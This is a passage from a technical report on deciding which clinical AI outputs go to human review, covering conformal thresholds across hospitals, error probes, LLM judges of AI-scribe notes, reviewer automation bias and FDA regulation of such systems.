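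The target was 90% coverage in both groups. The table gives the distance from that target, in percentage points, for the group further from it.

| eICU | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, test hospitals pooled | 4.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Separate thresholds, test hospitals pooled | 2.1 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Change when pooled | −1.9 | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| Change within individual hospitals | −0.45 | +0.23 | −0.04 |

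In the pooled data, separate thresholds look like a clear improvement for two of the models. Within hospitals, most of the improvement disappears, and for boosted trees the change reverses direction. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the three within-hospital changes is distinguishable from zero, so there is no clear evidence that separate thresholds help or harm within hospitals.

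At Beth Israel Deaconess, thresholds missed their coverage target even when moved between care units in the same hospital. With a single threshold, coverage in the worse group was off by 5.8 to 8.3 points on average. Separate thresholds reduced this to between 2.9 and 5.2 points. Each test involved only one unit, so pooling could not have made the errors look smaller.

Grouping patients by predicted risk often worked better than grouping them by missing data. When the team checked coverage in the groups defined by every eligible measurement, the worst group for boosted trees in eICU was 11.6 points off target with the missing-data thresholds and 2.0 points off with three risk groups, although the risk groups produced larger prediction sets. One practical advantage of the missing-data groups is that patients stay in the same group when the hospital changes its model, but the hospital would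 still have to set new thresholds.

### Why pooled data can mislead

Pooling patients from several hospitals can hide errors in two ways. One is that errors in opposite directions cancel. You, Ou and colleagues constructed an example with two hospitals of equal size, in which half the patients at each have the measurement. The separate thresholds give these coverage rates:

| | Measurement recorded | Measurement missing |
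|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 80% | 100% |
| Hospital 2 | 100% | 80% |
| Both pooled | 90% | 90% |

Pooled coverage is exactly on target in both groups, but each group's coverage is off by ten points at every hospital. The example uses exact probabilities and tests the thresholds on an unchanged population, so neither sampling error nor a population shift explains these gaps. The same could happen with an error probe. If two hospitals release the same number of outputs, and 2% are wrong at one and 8% at the other, a vendor could truthfully report an error rate of 5%.

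The other problem is that pooling gives more weight to the hospitals where a group is common. Suppose two hospitals have 1,000 patients each, and the measurement is missing for 100 patients at the first and 500 at the second. If coverage in this group is 70% at the first hospital and 92% at the second, pooled coverage is 88%, which looks nearly right. The average over the two hospitals is 81%. (These numbers are invented.)

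Both effects appeared in the eICU data. For boosted trees, giving each hospital the same weight in both groups was enough to turn an improvement of 0.5 points into a deterioration of 0.2. For the other two models, cancellation caused most of the distortion. Once errors in opposite directions no longer offset each other, the improvement shrank from 1.8 points to 0.7 for logistic regression and from 0.8 to 0.1 for the neural network.

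Reporting results for each hospital separately would solve this, but it requires many patients. The team simulated the two-hospital example to compare separate thresholds with a single one. With 25 test patients in each of the four cells, the pooled comparison favoured the wrong method or tied in 64% of runs, compared with 2% of runs with 1,000 patients per cell. Some of the real eICU hospitals had fewer than 40 test patients in one of the two groups, so their individual results are mostly noise.

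### Releasing the patients who have the event

The conformal target in that study is for coverage across all patients, and most patients in intensive care survive. With boosted trees and the missing-data thresholds, overall coverage in the eICU data was 89.5%, but only 16.1% of the patients who died had a prediction set that included death.

This doesn't violate the guarantee. Let $\pi$ be the share of patients who have the event, $C_1$ the coverage among them and $C_0$ the coverage among everyone else. If overall coverage is at least $1-\alpha$, then

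$$1-\alpha\;\le\;\pi C_1+(1-\pi)C_0\;\le\;\pi C_1+(1-\pi)$$

because $C_0$ can't be more than 1. Rearranging gives a floor for the patients with the event:

$$C_1\ge 1-\frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

The lung cancer cohort that Li, Liu and colleagues audited had a 22.8% death rate, so with $\alpha=0.10$ the floor is 1 − 0.10/0.228, or 56%. Mortality in the eICU data was below 11%, so the floor there is at most 9%, and 16.1% is allowed. The floor is zero when the event is no more common than $\alpha$. If a hospital treated "the model's output is wrong" as the event, and 10% of outputs were wrong as at site A, a method with a valid 90% guarantee could therefore miss every error.

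AUROC does not reflect this either. You, Ou and colleagues multiplied the predicted odds of death by four and set the thresholds again. The ranking, and therefore the AUROC, stayed the same and overall coverage barely moved, but coverage among the patients who died rose from 16% to 59%. Dividing the odds by four instead lowered it to 2%. A hospital that recalibrates its scores before setting a conformal threshold could therefore greatly change coverage for these patients without noticing. Setting thresholds jointly by risk and outcome raised coverage among patients who died to 91%, but 64% of patients then had both outcomes in their prediction set and would have gone to review.

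At $\alpha=0.10$, the same audit needed at least nine deaths in the labelled sample to set a separate threshold for patients who died. The cutoff position, $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, can't exceed the number of labelled deaths, $n$. The position is 9 with either eight or nine deaths, but with eight there is no ninth score. At $\alpha=0.05$, the minimum is 19 deaths. Below the minimum, the method includes death in every prediction set, so no patient can be released as low-risk.

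Li, Liu and colleagues calculate that if 22.8% of patients die, a hospital needs 60 labelled patients for a 95% chance of getting at least nine deaths. If the event is instead a model error that occurs in 10% of outputs, the same calculation gives about 140 outputs. Nine events are only enough to compute a threshold, and with so few, it would usually be set at the most extreme score among them.

### What the lung cancer audit released

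In this audit, as the theory section described, correcting the scores for the local death rate cut reviews sharply but released 39% of the patients who later died. The models came from a different cohort of lung cancer patients, but the audit set its thresholds with labels from the new cohort, so a lack of local labels wasn't the problem.

Among the patients that the corrected system released, 14.8% died within 24 months, compared with 22.8% of the whole cohort. The odds of death were lower by a factor of about 1.7 in the released group, which nobody would review. The result also depended heavily on which patients were in the labelled sample. In the worst 5% of the random splits, the system released at least 77% of the patients who died.

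Using 61 labeled patients instead of 31 to set thresholds cut the chance of having too few deaths for a separate threshold from 77% to 1%. But with separate thresholds, the system still sent 85% of patients to review and released 6.6% of those who died, apparently because the first model's scores did not separate the two groups well enough. These estimates are rough because the larger sample left only 31 patients for testing.

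The audit also included a conformal method designed for label shift. With the model based on features of the scans, it sent only 8% of patients to review and released 84.5% of those who died. Of the released patients, 20.8% died, which is hardly better than releasing patients at random. With the model based on clinical data, it sent everyone to review. A hospital that assumed pure label shift here could have ended up with either a useless system or a dangerous one, and the dangerous one would have looked efficient if judged only by its review rate.

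*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* suggests why predictions for people with a rare condition are so often released without review. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) trained models to recognise 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from records and chest X-rays, and deferred the predictions with the highest entropy. A model tends to give a rare condition a low probability in every patient, including those who have it. A low probability means low entropy, so the missed cases look certain and are released.

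The best of the standard models, which combined records and X-rays, had an AUROC of 0.739 on all patients. Among released patients, its AUROC averaged only 0.705 across different released shares. Temperature scaling, a common recalibration method, left this average at 0.705. Giving rare conditions more weight during training raised it to 0.764 but more than doubled the expected calibration error. By this measure, the model with the higher calibration error was better for deferral. AUROC among released patients is an awkward measure, though, because deferral changes the mix of patients with and without the condition, and the AUROC can fall even when fewer released predictions are wrong. All the data came from Beth Israel Deaconess, so the problem occurs even within one hospital.

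### Deferral rules fitted where they will be used

Some methods avoid the transfer problem by learning the deferral rule from local cases. An early example is CoDoC, introduced in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023). CoDoC needs the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each case in a tuning set. It uses these to learn at which scores the AI is more likely to be right than the clinician, and defers cases with other scores to the clinician.

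In retrospective data from UK breast screening, where two readers normally examine each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of five commercial AI systems. The team released the code, and CoDoC needs only the AI's output score, so a hospital could use it without access to hidden states. It could also take an error probe's score as input. But the right threshold depends on the skill of the local readers as well as on the AI, so a hospital with less experienced radiologists would need a different one even if its patients and scanners were identical.

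StratCP, the method in Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer*, adds a statistical guarantee. It works on top of a medical model without retraining it:

1. Collect cases from the hospital that will use the system, with the diagnoses confirmed by experts.
2. For each new patient, compare the model's confidence with its confidence in the labelled cases, which gives a p-value.
3. Release the patients with small enough p-values, choosing the cutoff so that the expected share of wrong answers among them stays below a limit such as 5%.
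4. For each remaining patient, produce a set of possible diagnoses, using only the labelled cases that the same rule would also have deferred.

The last step matters because deferred patients are harder to diagnose than average, so a set calibrated on all patients would miss their true diagnosis too often. The third step controls the error among released outputs, which ordinary conformal prediction does not. When the team predicted a mutation in brain tumours from microscope images with an error limit of 5%, 4.6% of StratCP's released positive calls were wrong, compared with 9.6% for standard conformal prediction. In an eye-disease task with 39 diagnoses, both methods stayed within the limit, and StratCP released about 119 patients, compared with 98 for the standard method. For brain tumour patients whom the system selected as likely to survive at least 18 months, it was right 95.4% of the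 time, compared with 77.7% for a simple threshold on the model's top prediction.

A second paper, also titled *Act or Defer*, applies StratCP to models of health records for tasks such as predicting length of stay or pancreatic cancer. It reports the largest gains for rarer and more serious outcomes, which the pooled thresholds above protected worst.

StratCP's guarantee is weaker than Learn-then-Test's because it limits the error rate only on average over possible samples, so a single hospital with an unlucky set of labelled cases could exceed 5%. StratCP also requires labels from the hospital where it will be used, and its results therefore don't show how well a threshold set at another hospital would work.

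### From benchmark notes to real ones

The evidence closest to a language model's output comes from AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from recorded consultations. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied whether a second language model can find important facts that a note leaves out. They built a benchmark by removing single facts from otherwise complete notes, and found two methods that worked better than asking the model whether anything was missing. One is a pipeline that lists the facts in the transcript, checks each one against the note, and flags the note if any critical fact is missing. The other does something similar with a single prompt, and flags every note it scores below 10 out of 10.

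The team then applied both methods, with their thresholds unchanged, to 261 notes from commercial scribes. A panel had verified an omission in 87 of these notes and cleared the other 174.

| | Benchmark notes | Vendor notes |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline: notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 51.7% |
| Pipeline: other notes flagged | 2.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt: notes with an omission flagged | 36.9% | 85.1% |
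| Single prompt: other notes flagged | 6.2% | 44.2% |

The real notes were less complete throughout, whereas a benchmark note lacked only the fact that the team had removed. The pipeline flagged an average of 2.0 facts as missing per vendor note, compared with 1.1 on the benchmark. The single prompt gave a perfect 10 to more than 90% of the complete benchmark notes but only 56% of the cleared vendor notes. Some of the false alarms may be real omissions that the panel overlooked, so the actual false-alarm rates could be lower.

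Suppose one note in five has an important omission. At the benchmark rates, the single prompt would send 12% of notes to review, and 14% of the released notes would have an omission. At the vendor rates, it would send 52% to review, and 6% of the released notes would have one. A clinic that had staffed for the benchmark rates would need more than four times the reviewing time it had planned. When Llama's probe moved from textbook prose to clinical notes, the workload fell instead and more errors got through, so the direction of a shift is hard to guess in advance.

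Resetting the threshold on the vendor notes made the single prompt usable again. It then flagged 32.2% of the notes with an omission and 5.2% of the others, while the best ordinary judge, at its original threshold, flagged 29.9% and 9.8%. If one note in five had an omission, the reset threshold would send about 11% of notes to review, and 15% of the released notes would still contain an omission. This is close to the prompt's modest performance on the benchmark.

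Fox and colleagues did not reset the pipeline's threshold, so it is unknown whether the pipeline can keep false alarms below 10% on real notes. Its flags were still somewhat useful because each one identifies the fact that seems to be missing. The pipeline flagged 45 of the notes with a verified omission, and an automatic comparison of the wording found that 34 of those flags identified the same fact as the panel. An error probe that scores a whole note can't identify the missing fact, so a reviewer would have to search the note for the problem.

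## Studies of human reviewers: what happens after a case is flagged or released

Sending an output to a clinician only helps if the clinician finds the error. At site A, the threshold flags 80 of the 100 wrong outputs. If reviewers catch 70% of those, they correct 56 errors and miss 24. The other 20 wrong outputs are released unflagged, so 44 errors remain, more than twice the 20 that were never flagged.

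The 70% is an assumption. Few studies measure what reviewers do with flagged outputs, and fewer still measure what happens to the rest.

### A better review queue, with perfect reviewers

A line of therapy is a stage of cancer treatment, such as the first drug combination or the one that follows a relapse. Researchers use it to decide which patients to compare, but records rarely state it, so clinicians infer it from the sequence of drugs. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini on this task using the records of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, whose cases clinicians had already judged. Each time the drugs changed or restarted, the model decided whether a new line had begun, and it was wrong in 56 of 780 decisions.

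The team's method for choosing patients to review reads no hidden states. It groups similar decisions, such as all the restarts of one type of drug pair, and estimates the chance of error from what clinicians decided earlier in that group:

$$\hat{p}=\frac{e+4\pi}{n+4}$$

Here $n$ is the number of reviewed decisions in the group where the model gave the same answer, and $e$ is the number of those that clinicians overturned. The starting estimate $\pi$ depends on how often clinicians began a new line in that group. Suppose they did so in 8 of 10 cases, and the model's answer is now that no new line has begun. The starting estimate is (8 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.75. If clinicians have overturned one of three such answers, the estimated chance of error is (1 + 3)/(3 + 4) = 0.57. The confidence for a patient is the product of the chances that each of their decisions is right.

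Clinicians review the patients with the lowest confidence, and their decisions update the estimates and go into the model's prompt as precedents. The simulation compared this with choosing patients at random, by the model's stated confidence, or with an oracle that knew which patients had errors. All four strategies used precedents the same way and reviewed seven patients per round. Each ran until unreviewed patients with at least one wrong decision made up 5% of the whole cohort. The last column gives the error among released outputs at that point, calculated from the other columns.

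| How patients were chosen | Share of cohort reviewed | Wrong among unreviewed patients |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% | 28% |
| Model's stated confidence | 62.2% | 13% |
| Clinicians' earlier decisions | 44.6% | 9% |
| Oracle | 29.8% | 7% |

Stated confidence did poorly because 96% of the scores were 8 or higher out of 10. The new method saved a good deal of review, but a team using it could not have stopped after reviewing 44.6% of the cohort, because it would not have known the true error. The method's estimate of the remaining error fell to 5% only after reviewers had checked a median of 56% of the cohort, when the true figure was 2.1%. With stated confidence, the estimate did not fall to 5% until they had checked 84%.

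Oni and colleagues work at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, which would benefit from cheaper review. Their 100 simulated cohorts each contain 100 of the same 136 patients, so the close agreement between runs is weak evidence about other patients or diseases. More seriously for deferral, the study gave every reviewed patient the clinician's answer and made no allowance for reviewer error. About 30% of patients had a wrong decision at the start, and review cut this to 5%, correcting roughly 25 in every 100 patients' decisions. If reviewers had missed 30% of those errors, the remaining error would have been over 12%. Reviewers who tend to accept the model's answer would also distort the method, because each wrong answer they accept raises its confidence in similar ones.

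### What clinicians miss without a flag

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how many errors a clinician faces when signing notes written by AI scribes. Three commercial scribes wrote 565 notes on 142 recorded, simulated or invented consultations. A language model proposed possible errors. The same model and a second one then tried to refute the more important ones, and a third settled disagreements. At least one error survived in 31.3% of notes. Two of the products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. In another case, a clinician suggested a thumb splint and immediately changed the plan to a wrist brace, but the note recorded that the splint had been applied.

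The 31.3% rate depends heavily on the standard of proof. In a sample of 115 notes, the strict panel found errors in 27.8%. When the team told one of the panel's models to apply the standard of an informal check before signing, it found errors in 96.5%. The scribes also had no patient records, and access to them might have prevented some invented names and dates. Excluding all invented names and dates, the overall rate falls to 24.8%.

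The census didn't test whether signing clinicians would have caught the errors. On that question, Fox and colleagues cite a preprint by Bergman and colleagues (2026) on 385 consultations in five countries. Clinicians working unaided found an error in 6.2% of the AI-written notes, and an automated reviewer found one in 24.4%. If the automated reviewer flagged exactly the notes that had errors, the clinicians caught about a quarter of them. But the automated reviewer may have counted harmless wording as error, and the census shows how much that can affect the count.

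The two groups have opposing commercial interests. Everyone who wrote the preprint is affiliated with the vendor whose scribe they tested. The clinicians' figure makes the scribe look better, so it counts slightly in their favour that they published both. Fox and colleagues sell evaluation tools, so they benefit if hospitals doubt that a clinician's signature is enough. A second preprint from Bergman's group suggests that the true number may be hard to establish at all. When ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine, their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

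Planting errors avoids this problem because the researchers know where the errors are. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, physicians missed on average two thirds of the AI-drafted patient messages that contained errors, according to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

Review can work much better than that. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words are often visible on the page, though, and omissions are harder to notice because the reader has to think of the missing fact. Clinicians can find omissions when asked to look for them. In a pilot by Taylor and colleagues (2026), physicians assessed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported accidental omissions in 18%.

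### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested it in a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. One group saw sound suggestions, while the other saw suggestions with serious errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

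Physicians given flawed suggestions scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given correct ones, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. It reports a 14-point reduction, presumably after a statistical adjustment, since the raw gap is 11.6. Theiirst group's top diagnosis was also right less often, by 18.3 points. Only half of that group's cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably larger than the average. However, part of the gap is help that the comparison group got from correct advice. The physicians saw no flags, so they were in the position of a clinician who reads a wrong output that the probe has released.

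Reviewers may defer to a flag as readily as to the AI's answer. To check the census, Fox and colleagues showed two clinicians a mixture of errors the panel had confirmed and candidates it had rejected, without saying which was which. The clinicians judged 45 of the 46 items to be errors, including all 13 rejected ones. The panel may have been too strict, but the team acknowledges that clinicians asked to check flags might tend to accept them. At site A, 180 of the 260 flagged outputs are correct, so a reviewer who trusted every flag would change many correct answers.

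### Whether clinicians check less when there is no flag

A clinician may still read a released output, for example before signing a note. Let $s$ be the share of errors that the probe flags, $r$ the share of flagged errors that reviewers catch, and $u$ the share of unflagged errors that they catch anyway. The total caught is

$$c=sr+(1-s)u$$

Suppose clinicians catch 60% of errors without a probe and 70% of the errors it flags. The table applies these rates to site A, to site C (where the scores had shifted), and to Llama's probe on clinical notes at a cutoff of 0.5.

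| | Site A | Site C | Llama, clinical notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Total caught if clinicians still find 60% of unflagged errors | 68% | 66% | 64% |
| Total caught if they find 30% | 62% | 55% | 44% |
| Total caught if nobody checks unflagged outputs | 56% | 44% | 25% |
| Catch rate on unflagged errors at which the gain disappears | 20% | 43% | 55% |

At site A, the share of unflagged errors that clinicians catch has to fall from 60% to 20% before the probe does harm. With Llama's probe on clinical notes, a fall from 60% to 55% is enough. A threshold that transfers badly therefore causes more damage if clinicians have learned to trust it, because more errors go unflagged and fewer clinicians look for them. The result also depends on how many errors clinicians catch without the probe. If they catch only a third, as in the study of patient messages, site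 A's probe would help even if nobody looked at an unflagged output, provided that reviewers caught 70% of the flagged errors.

No published trial appears to have directly tested whether the absence of an error-probe flag makes clinicians check less. The closest evidence comes from the small reviewer study in *CARE*. Three clinicians did 75 reviews of AI-written summaries, 37 with flags for possible omissions and unsupported sentences and 38 without. In each review, they highlighted important facts missing from the summary and then edited it.

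Omission coverage, the main result, rose from 50.4% to 79.0%. An omission counted as covered if the system flagged it, even when the clinician ignored the flag. The share of omissions that clinicians highlighted themselves rose only from 50.4% to 60.3%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

These averages also allow a rough comparison of flagged and unflagged omissions. The system flagged 56.7% of the true omissions, and clinicians found a further 22.3% on their own. By this estimate, clinicians highlighted about 67% of the flagged omissions, close to the 70% assumed above, and about 52% of the unflagged ones, almost the same as in the reviews without flags. The comparison therefore gives no sign that they became less careful when a flag was absent.

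That is mildly reassuring, but the three clinicians were co-authors of the paper, had the whole source text, and were instructed to look for omissions. A busy clinician who has seen hundreds of accurate notes may behave differently. Fox and colleagues report that delegates at a workshop run by the UK medicines regulator raised the concern that clinicians may check less as a product proves reliable.

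### Whether a good trigger frees attention for hard cases

Supporters of triggers can argue that clinicians who check everything check it superficially, and that a short list of doubtful cases lets them spend more time on each. The best evidence for this view is a second randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). With optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average rating from three other language models. This group's diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

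This is good evidence that a warning about a specific case can help physicians who have a language model's advice. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from the traffic light, because the same group also saw the benchmark figure. The overall score could also rise even if physicians caught slightly fewer errors under a green light, provided they caught many more under a red one. Since half the cases contained errors, participants had more reason to stay alert than clinicians at site A, where one output in ten is wrong.

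The 20-person pilot of guided deferral also found that reviewers improved with guidance, but it included only the cases the system had deferred. *CARE* gives less support to the idea of freed attention. Flags didn't change the time per review (11.3 minutes with them and 11.4 without). Clinicians corrected 56% of unsupported sentences with flags and 47% without, but within the assisted reviews they edited 51% of the flagged ones and 58% of the unflagged ones, so the flags probably didn't cause the difference. In GPT-5's check of 70 edited summaries, editing lowered the omission rate by about 12 points whether or not the clinician had seen flags. One clinician reported rewriting most summaries from scratch, which would leave little for flags to improve.

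Overall, the trials support showing physicians a warning about a doubtful case. They don't yet show that clinicians use the time saved on other cases to review the doubtful one more closely.

### Workload and alert fatigue

Reviewing takes time even when the output is correct. *For the record* reports that editing a draft note took an average of 4.5 minutes in simulation. At that rate, site A's 260 flagged outputs would take 19.5 hours to review, compared with 75 hours for all 1,000.

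Lowering site A's threshold so that it flags 90% of errors instead of 80% would send about 401 outputs to review, 141 more than before, and the share of flagged outputs that contain errors would fall from 31% to 22%. The extra reviews would take more than ten hours. If the longer queue lowered the share of flagged errors that reviewers catch from 70% to 62%, they would catch about 56% of all errors, the same as at the original threshold.

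Alert fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention to warnings after many false ones, makes such a fall plausible. But no controlled study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the share of language-model outputs sent to review and measured how many errors reviewers then caught. The reviewer study in *CARE* used only one setting, which showed clinicians an average of 25 omission flags per review. Only 17.7% of the flags were correct according to GPT-5's labels. Clinicians themselves highlighted about half of the flagged sentences. Strict labels may partly explain the low precision, because only 15.2% of the clinicians' own highlights were correct.

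Longer records would require much more patience from reviewers. One hospital's discharge records average 358 sentences, and meeting *CARE*'s 15% limit on unflagged omissions meant showing reviewers 236 sentences per patient. About 19% of those repeated something already shown, because clinicians often copy text from one note into the next.

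## What regulators now require of clinical AI that relies on human review

No regulator in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom appears to have written a rule specifically about error probes or set a limit on the error among released outputs. A hospital that wants to use a probe has to rely on general rules for medical software, several of which were still under revision in December 2026. The table gives short answers to four questions the hospital would face. An asterisk marks an answer inferred from rules that don't address the point directly.

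| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the probe part of the device? | Yes, if the manufacturer supplies both* | Yes, or an accessory with its own obligations* | As in the EU* |
| Must each site validate the threshold? | No explicit rule | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |
| Does a new base model or threshold need fresh review? | Often, unless an authorised change plan covers it* | Yes, if it could affect safety or performance* | Yes, if the change is significant* |
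| Who answers for errors among released outputs? | The manufacturer for the device's safety; state law decides who compensates patients* | The manufacturer for the device's safety; national law decides who compensates patients* | As in the EU* |

### When the FDA treats software as a device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law excludes software from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

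- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It works with medical information, such as lab results, discharge summaries or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a clinician's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, without replacing or directing the clinician's judgement.
- It lets the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the clinician doesn't primarily rely on them.

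The FDA issued this guidance on 29 January 2026, replacing a version issued three weeks earlier. It is final, but like all FDA guidance it is not legally binding.

These conditions make it important that the spine model reads the radiologist's written report and not the scan. The FDA counts a radiology report as medical information. One of its examples is software that turns a radiologist's findings into a proposed summary, including a specific diagnosis based on guidelines, for a clinician to review, revise and finalise. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device requirements for such software. It would oversee the software as a device if it also analysed the image, and would do the same for a product that writes reports from chest X-rays, as MedVersa does.

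The FDA also doesn't accept that clinicians can independently review recommendations for critical, time-sensitive decisions, because they are unlikely to have enough time. A sepsis alert that calls for immediate action would therefore probably count as a medical device, even if it used only lab results and notes.

A review trigger could bring otherwise unregulated software under regulation. In the FDA's examples a clinician finalises the output, whereas a trigger lets some outputs through without prompting a review. This changes little if a clinician still reads and signs each released output. The guidance doesn't cover released outputs that go straight into the record, but nobody has reviewed the basis for them, so the software arguably no longer meets the last condition.

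The FDA is clearer about software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers, which it considers a device. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft medical advice in reply to patients' messages, and a clinician checks every draft. If the hospital adds a probe and, to save clinicians' time, sends drafts with low error scores directly to patients, the software is advising patients and may come under regulation.

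To make independent review possible, the FDA also recommends that vendors describe in plain language how they developed and validated the software, where the data came from, and for which patient groups its performance was untested or highly variable. The software should also flag missing or unexpected inputs in its output. A clinician at site B could learn from such a description that the threshold came from site A, but the guidance includes no recommendation to test it at site B. An error score would contribute little to this review because it gives a chance of error without a reason, and no clinician can interpret the thousands of numbers used to compute it.

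The guidance defines automation bias to include failing to act because the software gave no prompt, as when a clinician overlooks an error in an unflagged output. It cites this bias to explain why clinicians must be able to review recommendations independently, but doesn't recommend measuring how often they miss unflagged errors.

The FDA may not oversee many of the outputs discussed so far. Its examples of software that is not a device include some that helps clinicians assemble discharge papers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the FDA has acknowledged it may not focus on some or all of the generative AI functions now used in healthcare, without identifying which. A hospital that buys an AI scribe may therefore have no FDA review to rely on for the scribe or any probe attached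 to it.

### Whether the probe is part of the device

Where the software is a medical device, the FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on 18 August 2026, gives the clearest indication of how the agency would treat a probe. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the FDA is considering assessing the final product as configured for use, rather than the foundation model alone. The firm notes that a product's performance may depend on its prompts, guardrails, workflow and user interface. A probe that a manufacturer builds into its product looks like a guardrail, and its threshold is part of the configuration, so under this approach the FDA would assess the base model, probe and threshold together.

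This would suit the evidence, because the error among released outputs depends on all three. The FDA also suggests that it may sometimes be right to evaluate the clinician and the AI working together. For a trigger, this evaluation would count the errors reviewers miss as well as those the probe misses.

The rules are less clear when another company sells the probe or a hospital trains its own. A separate probe could itself be a device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment, but neither the guidance nor the discussion paper settles the question. How to regulate hospital-built models in general is also disputed. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create a framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He argues that these models should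 be regulated, but not under the rules for commercial devices.

### Changing the base model or the threshold

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The main way to avoid repeated reviews is a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

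The FDA issued its first final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI on 4 December 2024 (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*). The current version, issued in August 2025, explains what a plan must contain, how the FDA reviews it, and when a change still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The FDA also allows plans for adapting a device differently at different sites.

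In principle, a manufacturer could use such a plan to set a probe's threshold at each hospital. The plan would fix in advance how many local labels to collect, which statistical test to apply and the maximum error rate allowed among released outputs. The guidance does not specifically address this use, so the manufacturer would have to persuade the FDA's reviewers that the procedure is reliable. The number of labels needed would also make the plan expensive to carry out at small sites.

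Replacing the base model would be harder to plan for, because the manufacturer would have to commit to tests before knowing how the new model's errors and hidden states differ from the old one's.

When a manufacturer rents its base model from another company, that company may change the model. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks how manufacturers can detect and respond to such updates, and Covington gives contracts and technical controls as examples. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, advises manufacturers in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) to negotiate fixed model versions and advance notice of changes. It has also proposed rerunning a performance test every night to catch unannounced updates. This could detect a changed model, but a test on a fixed set of cases would not detect changes in a hospital's patients or report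 templates.

### What the FDA is considering for generative AI

The discussion paper is not guidance, and the FDA says the paper doesn't set out expectations for future applications. The comment period closed on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice. Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years.

The paper grew out of a November 2024 meeting of the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts. In its briefing for the committee, the FDA said its approach to generative AI devices was similar in many ways to its approach to other AI devices. The second day's agenda included monitoring devices in use and managing changes to them, the two points where a fixed threshold is most vulnerable. The committee, which advises the FDA but can't make rules, discussed generative AI again in November 2025.

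The paper proposes rating the risk of each software function by how independently it acts, from giving information to acting without supervision, and by how much harm an incorrect output could cause. The paper doesn't place review triggers on these scales. However, releasing an output without a clinician's review makes a system more independent, so the same model could rate as riskier when a trigger selects which outputs a clinician reviews than when a clinician checks them all. The paper also leaves open how much evidence each combination of independence and harm would require.

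Manufacturers would test a product on up to ten kinds of ability before selling it. Innolitics lists one of these as "Calibration, uncertainty, clinical deferral", which is the closest the FDA has come to describing the purpose of an error probe. Under this heading, the FDA would treat false confidence about contested or outdated information as a safety failure. A probe trained only to predict correctness could do badly on such a test, as it did in the outdated-facts experiments.

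A calibration test would not check the threshold, but another proposed test comes closer. It assesses how well a product recognises and escalates urgent cases, and it penalises both too little and too much escalation. If the FDA applied the same principle to deferral, a manufacturer couldn't pass just by sending nearly every case to review.

The FDA would then want to confirm the results under realistic clinical conditions. Its options range from retrospective tests on real patient data to prospective studies. One is shadow deployment, in which the system runs in a hospital but clinicians don't see its outputs. This would be a safe way to measure how well a probe's threshold performs on local patients, if someone labels a sample of the outputs. It could not show how clinicians would respond to the flags.

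According to the paper, adjudicators of the outputs should be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer, and the FDA would apply this to language models used as judges. Such a rule would affect many of the studies described earlier, in which a language model supplied the labels. For example, a manufacturer that built its product on an OpenAI model could not use GPT-5-mini to grade it.

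### Monitoring after the product is on sale

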